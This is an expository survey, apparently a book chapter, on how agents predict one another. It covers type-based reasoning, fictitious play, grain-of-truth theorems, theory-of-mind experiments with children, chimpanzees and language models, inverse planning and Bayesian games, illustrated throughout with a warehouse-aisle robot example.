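Type-based reasoning starts from a set of possible types for the other agent instead of building a model from scratch. The types can come from an expert, from earlier encounters or from the task itself, and each can be a black box as long as it gives probabilities for actions. One of the types can be a frequency counter that learns during the interaction.

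Classification is useful when a player needs only a broad description of its opponent. In StarCraft, a strategy game, players build armies. Weber and Mateas trained programs on recorded games to recognize which of six strategies an expert was following and predict when various units would appear. An agent can then switch to a plan prepared for the recognized strategy. But designers usually train the classifier before the game, and it can be difficult to revise during play.

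In plan recognition, the observer looks for a goal that would explain the agent's actions so far. This helps with long-range planning but often doesn't determine the next action, since a plan may allow its steps in several orders. Most of these methods also assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching, so they are poorly suited to an opponent who might try to mislead the observer.

### When the record misleads

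Suppose a third maker's robots enter the warehouse and go 40 percent of the time. The aisle robot still considers only two types. Over many meetings it sees more waits than goes, so it becomes almost certain that the newcomer is cautious and predicts a 0.2 chance that it will go. The aisle robot therefore goes every time and loses 2 per meeting on average, when it could have got 0 by waiting. More data only makes it more confident. Albrecht and Stone point out that these beliefs can't reveal that the list of types is wrong, because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the types on the list. A robot that counted frequencies instead would settle at 0.4 and wait.

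A missing type does little harm if a similar one is on the list. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in which agents pursued a target on a grid alongside unfamiliar teammates. Barrett and colleagues' planner could perform well without the teammates' true types on its list, as long as the list included types that behaved similarly. In the aisle, mistaking a robot that goes 30 percent of the time for a cautious one does no harm, because both are below the threshold of 1/3.

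The other agent may also change. Suppose a cautious robot waits 80 times and goes 20 times in its first 100 meetings, and then an update makes it assertive. A robot that counts frequencies needs about 28 more meetings before its estimate of the chance of "go" rises above 1/3. Until then it keeps choosing "go" and loses an average of 14 per meeting. The robot that reasons about types takes longer, about 100 meetings. It assumes that the other robot has always had the same type, so each new "go" only cancels an old "wait" until the evidence for the two types is balanced.

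The usual remedy is to give older observations less weight. If the counter reduces the weight of everything it has seen by a tenth after each meeting, its estimate will typically pass 1/3 about three meetings after the change. But it will also react to chance. If its estimate is 0.2, seeing the other robot go twice in a row is enough to make it wait, and a cautious robot that hasn't changed will do that fairly often. Smyrnakis and Veres (2018), in *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams*, attribute the slowness of ordinary fictitious play to its assumption that opponents never change strategy. Their robots instead track how the other robots' tendencies shift, using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a drifting quantity from noisy readings. Smyrnakis and Veres proved that their method converges in a class of games that includes many team tasks,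 where anything that helps one robot also helps the team.

Simple counting works worst against an agent that is learning about the observer at the same time. Suppose both aisle robots use fictitious play, start with one count for each action, and wait when going and waiting are worth the same. At the first meeting, each predicts that the other will go with probability 1/2, so both wait. At the second, each predicts 1/3, and both wait again. At the third, each predicts 1/4, so both go and collide. The collision raises both predictions to 0.4, so they wait twice more and then collide again. This cycle repeats forever, so they collide at every third meeting, neither ever gets through, and each loses 6.7 per meeting on average.

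Each robot correctly predicts that the other will go about a third of the time. If both went at random and independently with probability 1/3, they would be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Fictitious play has led the robots to the equilibrium frequencies, but they act in step, while each assumes that the other chooses at random and independently.

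A robot could try to learn more by choosing actions that reveal the other's type. Type-based planners can include the value of this information in their calculations. But Carmel and Markovitch warned that an experimental action can change the agent under study. If a robot goes at random a few times to see what happens, the other robot may conclude that its partner is aggressive.

### When learners can come to predict each other

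In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that learners who adapt to each other can succeed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates the conditions for this result. The players repeat the same game forever, and each knows its own payoffs and sees every action the others take. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule, and chooses a strategy that maximizes its expected total payoff, with later rounds usually counting for less. Finally, each player's beliefs must give positive probability to any course of events that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies, a condition called absolute continuity. A player can meet this condition by having a "grain of truth" in its initial beliefs, which means that they give the others' actual strategies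 some positive probability, however small.

Under these conditions, the players' predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to what will happen. Their play also comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the process takes.

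The two colliding robots fail the last condition. Starting each count at one is equivalent to a Bayesian belief that the other robot chooses as if by flipping a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. This belief gives some probability to any finite run of actions. But it gives only about one chance in a billion to a run of thirty meetings in which the other robot repeats "wait, wait, go", and that probability shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The belief has no grain of truth because it excludes the possibility that the other robot follows a pattern.

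Even a small grain of truth in the robot's prior is enough to fix this. Suppose the robot gives a 1 percent chance to the hypothesis that the other agent repeats "wait, wait, go" whatever happens, and divides the rest equally between the assertive and cautious types. If the hypothesis is true, the robot will give it about 90 percent probability after nine meetings, and can then safely go at two out of every three meetings.

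But the other robot may be a fictitious player rather than a machine that repeats a pattern. Once this robot starts going at two meetings out of three, the other will count how often it goes, expect it to go again and give way every time, so learning the pattern makes it disappear. To keep a grain of truth, this robot's hypotheses must include how the other responds to a robot that reasons in exactly this way. If the other robot reasons the same way, its hypotheses must also include this robot's strategy.

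### Why rational players may fail to predict each other

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this mutual fit is impossible under some natural-looking requirements. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary of his results, no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as one that swaps its actions.
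- Purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a strategy that doesn't, and that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives at least some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies roughly illustrates the difficulty. Two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides are the same, and the other wins if they differ. If the matcher follows a rule that never randomizes, a set of rules with enough variety also contains one that computes which side the matcher will show and then shows the opposite. The matcher loses every round against this rule, so it has failed either to predict the other player's choices or to act on its predictions.

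The theorem covers only games that meet two conditions. First, no action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. Second, the most a player can guarantee with one fixed action is less than it can get by responding to the other's strategy, even if the other chooses that strategy to hurt it. The aisle game fails the second condition because a robot can guarantee 0 by waiting, and the other robot can keep it from getting more than 0 by always going.

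In a related result from 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied players who choose rationally given their beliefs, and changed each player's payoffs by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. In matching pennies, a rational player has a reason to randomize only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. After the random change, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so neither player randomizes. If each could predict the other, each would use its prediction to win, but they can't both win, so they must either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. For almost every such change to the payoffs, the players don't learn to predict each other and don't reach a Nash equilibrium.

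The aisle game is easier here too, because if one robot always goes and the other always waits, each can predict the other perfectly and neither has a reason to change. The danger is greatest in contests where being predictable is a weakness, as it is for poker players and security guards choosing patrol routes.

### The grain-of-truth problem

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that set. Small examples have been known since Kalai and Lehrer's paper. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever. This strategy is of the same kind, so each player's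 beliefs include the other's actual strategy.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that the example fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. The best response is then no longer in the set. For instance, a player who has defected may now find it worthwhile to cooperate again to see whether the other forgives, which no strategy in the original set would do. Including every possible strategy is not an option either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each one a positive probability.

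If two agents each simulate the other simulating itself, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about programs. A program gives the oracle a description of another program and a number, and the oracle reports whether the described program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below that number. The described program may also consult the oracle, so two agents can each use it to predict what the other will do without simulating the other.

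The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produces the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead gives each answer with equal probability, the program produces each output half the time, so neither output is more likely and neither answer is false. The oracle may randomize only when the probability exactly equals the number in the question, or when the program might never finish.

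Leike and colleagues proved that the set of strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents the result for a single Bayesian agent, whose beliefs contain a grain of truth even when its environment includes other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

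A grain of truth isn't always enough when the players must also learn the rules of the game. A robot that thinks a shortcut may wreck it will never take the shortcut, and so may never learn that it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try things that a pure maximizer would avoid, though in the real world some of them may turn out to be dangerous. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

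Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, judge that it did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply a proof. In matching pennies, their Bayesian players who care mostly about the current round eventually show each side of the coin about half the time.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the set of strategies lacks some of the properties those theorems require. It contains a randomizing strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate, which violates Nachbar's purity condition. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because payoffs in this setting can't be shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions worth exactly the same.

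The new proofs also show that the strategies can be limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer. A programmer could therefore approximate such an agent in principle, but couldn't tell how close the current guess was or whether it was good enough to use.

A more serious restriction is that all players must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and they may settle the undetermined cases differently. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify for people, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The players therefore start out coordinated in one respect, whereas two robots from different makers do not.

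### Agents that also predict themselves

An agent might not know its own strategy in advance either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own future actions along with everything else. These agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate.

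What such an agent learns about itself can change what it expects of others. Suppose the aisle robot knows that both robots run the same program, but not whether that program is assertive or cautious. If it sees itself wait, it has evidence that the program is cautious. The probability it gives to the other robot going then falls from 0.5 to 0.32, just as if it had seen the other robot wait. If it then learns that the other robot also waited, the probability falls to 0.24 after a single meeting.

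Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents with a preference for simple hypotheses tend to expect similarities between agents. A universe that contains two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so these agents give it a higher prior probability. Their agents also follow evidential decision theory, so they cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma.

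They also proved that, given a grain of truth, such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. They too use reflective oracles to construct agents that have the grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle easier to accept when an agent uses it to predict both itself and its environment, since only one agent then needs the oracle.

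### How people and language models predict an opponent

Real players have no oracle, but researchers can try to work out what kind of prediction their play depends on. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models at rock-paper-scissors. It uses existing records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots. Some bots followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's previous move. Others used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one, and always played the move that would beat it. Wang and colleagues then had each of four language models play 20 games against every bot, with instructions based on those given to the people.

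Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 found the pattern-following bots' patterns sooner than people did and beat the bots more often, though people who kept playing ended up winning at a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't use the growing record of the game. Neither the people nor the models could exploit the most complex of these bots.

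To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues searched for short computer programs that would predict each player's next move. Their search tool, AlphaEvolve, has a language model write programs, scores them, and has the model revise the better ones. Programs scored higher if they were simpler and if they more accurately predicted games they hadn't been fitted to. For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

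Every program that Wang and colleagues selected contained a model of the opponent. The program fitted to human play tracked only how often the opponent had made each of the three moves, much as in fictitious play, and so did GPT OSS 120B's. The programs for the two Gemini models kept nine numbers, for how often each move followed each of the opponent's previous moves, and GPT 5.1's program kept 27. Tracking which move follows which soon makes it possible to predict an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, whereas counting single moves doesn't help. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models won more because they kept more detailed models of their opponents.

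That explanation is plausible, but the programs differ in other ways too. The human program also stored a value for each of its own moves, given what both players had done in the previous round. Using these values can exploit some patterns without predicting the opponent. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also used what its unplayed moves would have earned, which could speed up learning by itself. Researchers would have to remove these parts one at a time to know how much the opponent model contributes.

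None of the programs allowed for an opponent that was also modelling the player. This fits the results, since the players mostly did worse against the bots that adapted to them than against the others. The human program describes an average player, so it may not fit an expert. Wang and colleagues, who all worked for Google during the study, also caution that their programs are only hypotheses about how the players choose. A program can predict a language model's moves without resembling anything the model computes, and they propose looking for the opponent counts in the models' internal activity.

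## Predicting other agents from what they want and believe

A record of past actions is a good guide only while the situation stays much the same. Suppose the aisle robot has met the other robot a hundred times and seen it go ninety times. One morning there is a spill, and the warehouse controller sends both robots a notice that the aisle is closed. An hour later the floor is dry, and the controller sends a second notice reopening the aisle. The aisle robot gets both notices, but the other robot was behind a steel rack when the second was sent and may have missed it. The two then arrive at opposite ends of the aisle.

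Going by the record, the other robot will go with probability 0.9. But at every meeting on record both robots knew that the aisle was open, so no way of sorting those meetings will show what the other does after missing a notice. The aisle robot can still make a prediction if it supposes that the other wants to reach the far end and asks what it believes about the aisle. Suppose the other goes with probability 0.9 if it believes the aisle is open and 0.05 if it believes the aisle is closed. If *x* is the probability that it believes the aisle is open, the probability that it goes is:

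*p* = 0.9*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*)

| Chance that the other believes the aisle is open | Predicted chance that it goes | Expected value of going | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −17 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.645 | −9.35 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 5.95 | Go |
| 0 | 0.05 | 8.5 | Go |

In every row, the aisle is open and the other robot's record is the same. Only the other robot's likely belief differs, and this reverses the aisle robot's best action. With these numbers, the aisle robot should go whenever *x* is below 1/3.

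Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that reasoning about other minds could help machines predict rare situations. But he notes that if agents learn to reason this way by watching others, it isn't obvious how this helps them predict situations they haven't observed. In the aisle example, at least, the situation is a new combination of familiar parts. The 0.9 comes from the record, the 0.05 from assuming that a robot with a delivery to make won't drive into a closed aisle, and the value of *x* from how well the radio works behind the racks.

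### The false-belief test

Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have it, defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and one can use them to predict behavior.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach some bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the bars. At the end of each tape she got two photographs, one of which showed the person solving the problem, for instance by stepping onto a box. She chose that photograph in 21 of 24 trials. All three of her mistakes came on one problem, in which the person had to take heavy cement blocks off a box before moving it.

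Sarah couldn't have succeeded just by matching objects, because all the objects appeared in every tape. She might, however, have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had climbed and reached for things herself. Premack and Woodruff accepted that such associations explain what an animal expects in highly familiar situations, but argued that expectations in new situations have to come from a theory. They thought Sarah had worked out what the person wanted and knew, though they conceded that this experiment couldn't decide between the explanations.

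Several commentators, including Dennett, saw why it couldn't. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) restates their point with an example. Someone who knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another person looking for food may expect that person to look in the basket. This needn't involve any thought about the other person's beliefs, because the chocolate really is there. Predicting from a belief gives the same answer as predicting from the facts when the belief is true, and the two methods give definite and opposite answers only when it is false.

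The same is true in the aisle. A robot that models only the world notes that the aisle is open and predicts 0.9. A robot that also models the other agent's belief predicts 0.9 too if the second notice got through, so an observer can't tell the two robots apart. If the notice certainly didn't get through, the first robot still predicts 0.9 and waits, while the robot that models belief predicts 0.05 and goes.

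Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested changing the situation while the person in the scene isn't looking. For example, Sarah might see somebody turn a key behind the person's back. He also objected to the idea that an animal could work out what someone wants without considering what they think, since actions reflect both. He worried that nobody knew what Sarah thought her task was when she picked photographs. He preferred to give the chimpanzee a coordination problem, where her best action depends on what her partner is about to do, and to infer her prediction from what she does. The two robots in the aisle face this kind of problem.

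Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in one place and goes out, and his mother moves it while he is away. The child, who knows it has been moved, is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, Wimmer and Perner gave two such stories to children aged three to nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting doesn't explain most of the errors, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place only about 20 percent of the time.

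Wimmer and Perner then gave the character a goal, which was either to tell a friend where the object was or to deceive a rival. Because the character wrongly thought the object was still in its first place, he would send the friend there and the rival to the place where the object actually was. Children who had passed the first part got both right 85 percent of the time. They were combining the character's belief with his goal to predict his action, and they changed their prediction when the goal changed.

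Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which Sally leaves something in her basket and Anne moves it to a box. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) report that, across hundreds of studies, children under four systematically fail false-belief tasks but pass matching tasks in which the character's belief is true.

Bloom and German think that three-year-olds who fail the false-belief test may still have a theory of mind. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no beliefs, so their difficulty may lie in setting aside what they can see is true. Even two-year-olds adjust to what others know. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, they were more likely to name a toy and point to it if their parent had been out of the room when it was put on a shelf. Bloom and German conclude that the test is informative when a child passes it, but often not when a child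 fails.

Thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed recent research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know. At that time there was no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

### Inverse planning

In the aisle example, the aisle robot simply had a value for *x*. It can also work out what the other believes from what it sees the other do. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described how people might do this, in a method they called inverse planning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, set it out formally. Planning runs forwards: the state of the world affects what an agent observes, its observations change its beliefs, and its beliefs and goals lead to actions. The observer sees the actions and reasons backwards:

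1. List the beliefs and goals the other agent might have, and give each combination a starting probability.
2. For each combination, work out how likely a sensible planner with that belief and goal would be to do what the other agent did.
3. Update the probability of each combination by Bayes's rule.
4. Work out what each combination would lead the other agent to do next, and average these predictions using the new probabilities.

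As a formula, with the belief and the goal treated as independent at the start, the first three steps are:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total.

The probabilities in the second step can come from the softmax rule. With β = 0.5, a robot goes with probability 0.9 if it thinks going is worth about 4.4 more than waiting, and with probability 0.05 if it thinks going is worth about 5.9 less. The observer therefore needs only an estimate of how much the other robot would gain or lose by going, and can recalculate the probability if that amount changes.

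Suppose the aisle robot starts with *x* at 0.7. It predicts that the other will go with probability 0.645, so it waits. The other robot waits too. A robot that believed the aisle was open would have waited with probability 0.1, and one that believed it was closed with probability 0.95:

- Believes open: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- Believes closed: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285

Dividing by the total of 0.355 gives a probability of about 0.2 that the other believes the aisle is open. If nothing has changed its belief in the meantime, the chance that it will go next is about 0.22. Going is now worth about 3.5, so the aisle robot should go. A robot that relied on the record would have counted 90 goes in 101 meetings and kept waiting.

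This calculation assumed that the other robot was trying to get through. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it is instead heading for a charger on its own side. If it is heading there, it would go with probability 0.05 whatever it believed.

| Belief about the aisle | Goal | Probability before | Chance of waiting | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Far end | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
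| Closed | Far end | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Open | Charger | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Closed | Charger | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The same wait now has another possible explanation, so it lowers the probability that the other robot believes the aisle is open only to 0.4, which illustrates Bennett's point. The aisle robot should still go, since the chance that the other will go is 0.15. If the controller then repeats the second notice on a channel that reaches everyone, that chance rises only to 0.56, because the notice corrects a false belief but does not change the other robot's goal, which may be to reach the charger. The chance would rise to 0.9 if the far end were the other robot's only possible goal.

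The starting probabilities for another agent's beliefs can come from what that agent is likely to have observed. Milch and Koller assume that all agents begin with the same probabilities, which later differ only because the agents observe different things. When it is unclear whether an agent observed something, Milch and Koller add a variable for whether it did. In the aisle, this variable would record whether the second notice arrived. If reception behind the racks works seven times in ten, *x* is 0.7.

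Like reasoning about types, the method can't find an explanation that isn't on its list, such as a dead battery. It also assumes that the other agent plans sensibly, so the observer needs some idea of how that agent plans. When there is no evidence about how it plans, Cuzzolin recommends that a machine use its own way of thinking to simulate the other agent. That should work well for two robots from the same maker, but less well for a robot predicting a forklift driver.

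### Learned predictors and AutoToM

Some researchers have left out the explicit planner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recursive, Bayesian and neural models of theory of mind from before language models became dominant, and cites Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) for the neural kind. A neural predictor learns from examples how agents behave, so nobody has to write out the possible beliefs or solve the other agent's planning problem during a meeting. But its predictions depend on those examples, and if none includes an agent that has missed a notice, the network may do no better than the record of a hundred meetings. It also gives no separate figure for the other agent's belief that an engineer could check.

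AutoToM keeps the Bayesian calculation but uses a language model for the parts that people used to write. Given a story and a question about a character, the language model extracts a timeline of events, actions and remarks. It then proposes the few mental variables that seem necessary, such as what the character saw and believes, and suggests possible values for each. The program discards the unlikely values. The language model estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as how likely the character would be to take an action if she held a certain belief, and the program combines the estimates using Bayes's rule.

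If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM expands its model of the character. It scores each model by the certainty of the resulting answer, minus a small penalty for each mental variable. It adds the variable that raises the score most, and if that isn't enough, it includes an earlier moment of the story.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then nibbles them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM had to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model included the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.5 that she believes they are fresh. The program then added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is much more likely to start arranging roses that she believes are fresh, so Kavya's action is evidence that she believes these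 roses are.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions. It answered 80.9 percent correctly on average, while GPT-4o, the language model it used for its estimates, got 63.4 percent when answering directly. The gain was largest on a set with exceptionally long stories, where accuracy rose from 44 to 75.5 percent. When Zhang and colleagues chose the mental variables by hand, the average rose only to 82.7 percent, so letting the program choose them lost little accuracy. Specialized methods can still do better on the tasks they were designed for. SymbolicToM, which tracks each character's beliefs in a graph, got 98.6 percent on one set where AutoToM got 88.3.

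Both cases used the same language model, so the improvement must come from the way AutoToM organizes the problem. But the calculation depends on the language model's estimates, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the model sometimes produces irrelevant possibilities and that its estimates can be inaccurate when several possibilities are alike. AutoToM can also predict an agent's next action by treating that action as the unknown. However, each answer takes several calls to a language model, which could be a drawback for a robot waiting at an aisle.

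### Putting the questions to language models

Researchers also gave the children's tests to language models. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed them, though nobody had trained the models to do so. He suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

Critics replied that the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a model may have memorized them. Kosinski tried to rule this out in a study published in 2024. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

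Rewording the stories rules out memorized sentences, but a model might still have learned that the right answer in these stories is nearly always the one that is no longer true. Tomer Ullman tested this in 2023 by making small changes that removed the false belief. In one classic story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. In many such cases, GPT-3.5 answered the original story correctly but failed to recognize that the belief was different in the altered one.

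GPT-3.5 made the opposite errors from three-year-olds, who pass when the character's belief is true and fail when it is false. The model passed on the familiar story, where the belief is false, and failed when a change to the story made the belief true. These errors are much easier to explain if the model was following a pattern than if it was working out what the character could see. They also limit how far Bloom and German's advice applies to machines, because passing is much weaker evidence about a model that may have read the story thousands of times than about a child who has never heard it.

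Still, Ullman tested particular models, and his results don't show that every later success comes from memory. Researchers responded with harder and less familiar tests. FANToM, published in 2023, based its questions on interactions instead of stock stories. ToMBench consists of 2,860 questions in English and Chinese, covering 31 social abilities, all newly written so that none could have been in the training data. Once published, however, new questions can end up in the training data of later models, so ExploreToM instead uses a program that searches for stories that are difficult for models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories. Further training on stories from the same program raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, though part of that gain could come from learning patterns in the program's stories.

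In 2026 researchers still disagree about what the scores mean. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that leading models perform as well as people across a range of tests, but the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024. They add that early claims that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously don't hold up on tests designed to expose shortcuts. Cuzzolin finds that most authors are skeptical. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) calls the question contested and describes a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 open-weight models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. This suggests a real improvement with size, though a model can be sensitive to such cues without reliably answering correctly.

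More reasoning doesn't always help either. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three sets of theory-of-mind questions tended to fall as models reasoned for longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning tended to restore accuracy. In a 2025 method called thought-tracing, a model lists hypotheses about what a character thinks and reweighs them after each action, much as in inverse planning. With this method, the model produced shorter reasoning than leading reasoning models of the time and answered more accurately on several benchmarks. The organization of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length.

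Nearly all of these tests measure what researchers call literal theory of mind, the ability to describe or predict someone else's thoughts or actions. A model can do this well without showing functional theory of mind, which means choosing actions that suit the agent it is interacting with.

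## Beliefs about beliefs and how deep to reason

In the example of the closed aisle, only robot A was predicting what robot B would do, but B needs to predict A too. Each robot should go if the other is unlikely to. A's best action therefore depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on.

A belief about what another agent believes is a second-order belief. Suppose both robots received the notice reopening the aisle. A knows that B received it, but B doesn't know whether A did. Let *y* be the probability B assigns to A knowing that the aisle is open. With the same figures as before, B predicts that A will go with probability 0.9*y* + 0.05(1 − *y*).

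| *y* | B's prediction that A will go | B's best action | A's best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | Go | Wait |
| 0.7 | 0.645 | Wait | Go |

In both rows, the aisle is open and both robots know it. The rows differ only in B's belief about A's belief, and this difference reverses what A should do. The table applies when B predicts A's action from the old figures. If B suspects that A is working from this table, B needs a belief about A's belief about B's belief.

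People reason about each other's beliefs in games. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees the opponent miss it. The player decides to leave the piece there and make the next move elsewhere, but plays quickly, because a long pause might make the opponent look for a reason.

### Common knowledge and Harsanyi's types

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement over a loudspeaker can create common knowledge, since each listener can tell that the others hear it too. Private messages can't do this if they sometimes get lost. Suppose B sends A a notice that an aisle is open, and A confirms receiving it. If the confirmation arrives, B learns that A knows the aisle is open, but A doesn't know whether it arrived. If B then confirms the confirmation, B doesn't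 know whether that message arrived. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein analyzed a coordination game with automatic confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost. He showed that rational players would act as if no message had arrived, however many had.

No one can write out an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, but Harsanyi's types offer a shorter description. A player's type specifies what the player wants and what it believes about the other players' types. Each of those types also specifies beliefs about other players' types, so a short list of types can generate the whole series.

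Suppose each robot is either ordinary or urgent. An ordinary robot gains 10 from a clear passage, as before, and an urgent one gains 40. Both lose 20 in a collision. Each robot knows its own type, and it is common knowledge that each is urgent with probability 0.4, independently of the other. Suppose urgent robots go and ordinary ones wait. Each robot then faces a 0.4 chance that the other will go:

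- For an ordinary robot, going is worth 10 − 30 × 0.4 = −2, so it should wait.
- For an urgent robot, going is worth 40 − 60 × 0.4 = 16, so it should go.

Each type is best-responding, so this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The single number 0.4 determines every level of belief. A assigns probability 0.4 to B being urgent, is sure that B assigns the same probability to A being urgent, and so on.

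In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved that a large enough set of types can represent any coherent series of beliefs about beliefs. But the players' types don't determine which equilibrium they will reach. In this example, there is also an equilibrium where A always goes and B always waits, whatever their types. Harsanyi's usual assumption that the players start from the same probabilities is also strong for robots from different makers.

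### What rationality alone rules out

A player might try to predict others using only the fact that they are rational. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which predictions this allows. Their procedure first removes every action that isn't a best response to any belief. It then removes every action that is a best response only to beliefs that assign some probability to the removed actions, and repeats this step until no more actions can be removed. The remaining actions are called rationalizable.

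For example, suppose B's cargo is so fragile that B loses 5 by going even when the aisle is clear. Going is then never a best response for B, so it can be ruled out. A knows this and should expect B to wait, which rules out waiting for A. But if both robots have the ordinary payoffs, neither action can be ruled out for either robot. A can justify going because it expects B to wait, because it thinks B expects A to go, and so on forever. It can justify waiting in the same way. Every outcome therefore remains possible, including a collision, even if it is common knowledge that both robots are rational.

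### When beliefs form an equilibrium

In that collision, at least one robot's expectation was wrong. Nash equilibrium rules out such errors. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, define it as a set of actions in which each player best-responds to its conjecture, or belief about what the other players will do, and the conjecture is correct.

In 1995 Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that two players' conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the other is rational. Suppose robots A and B each think the other will go with probability 0.1. Both should then go. But if each knows these things about the other, each can work out that the other will go, so neither can still think the probability is 0.1.

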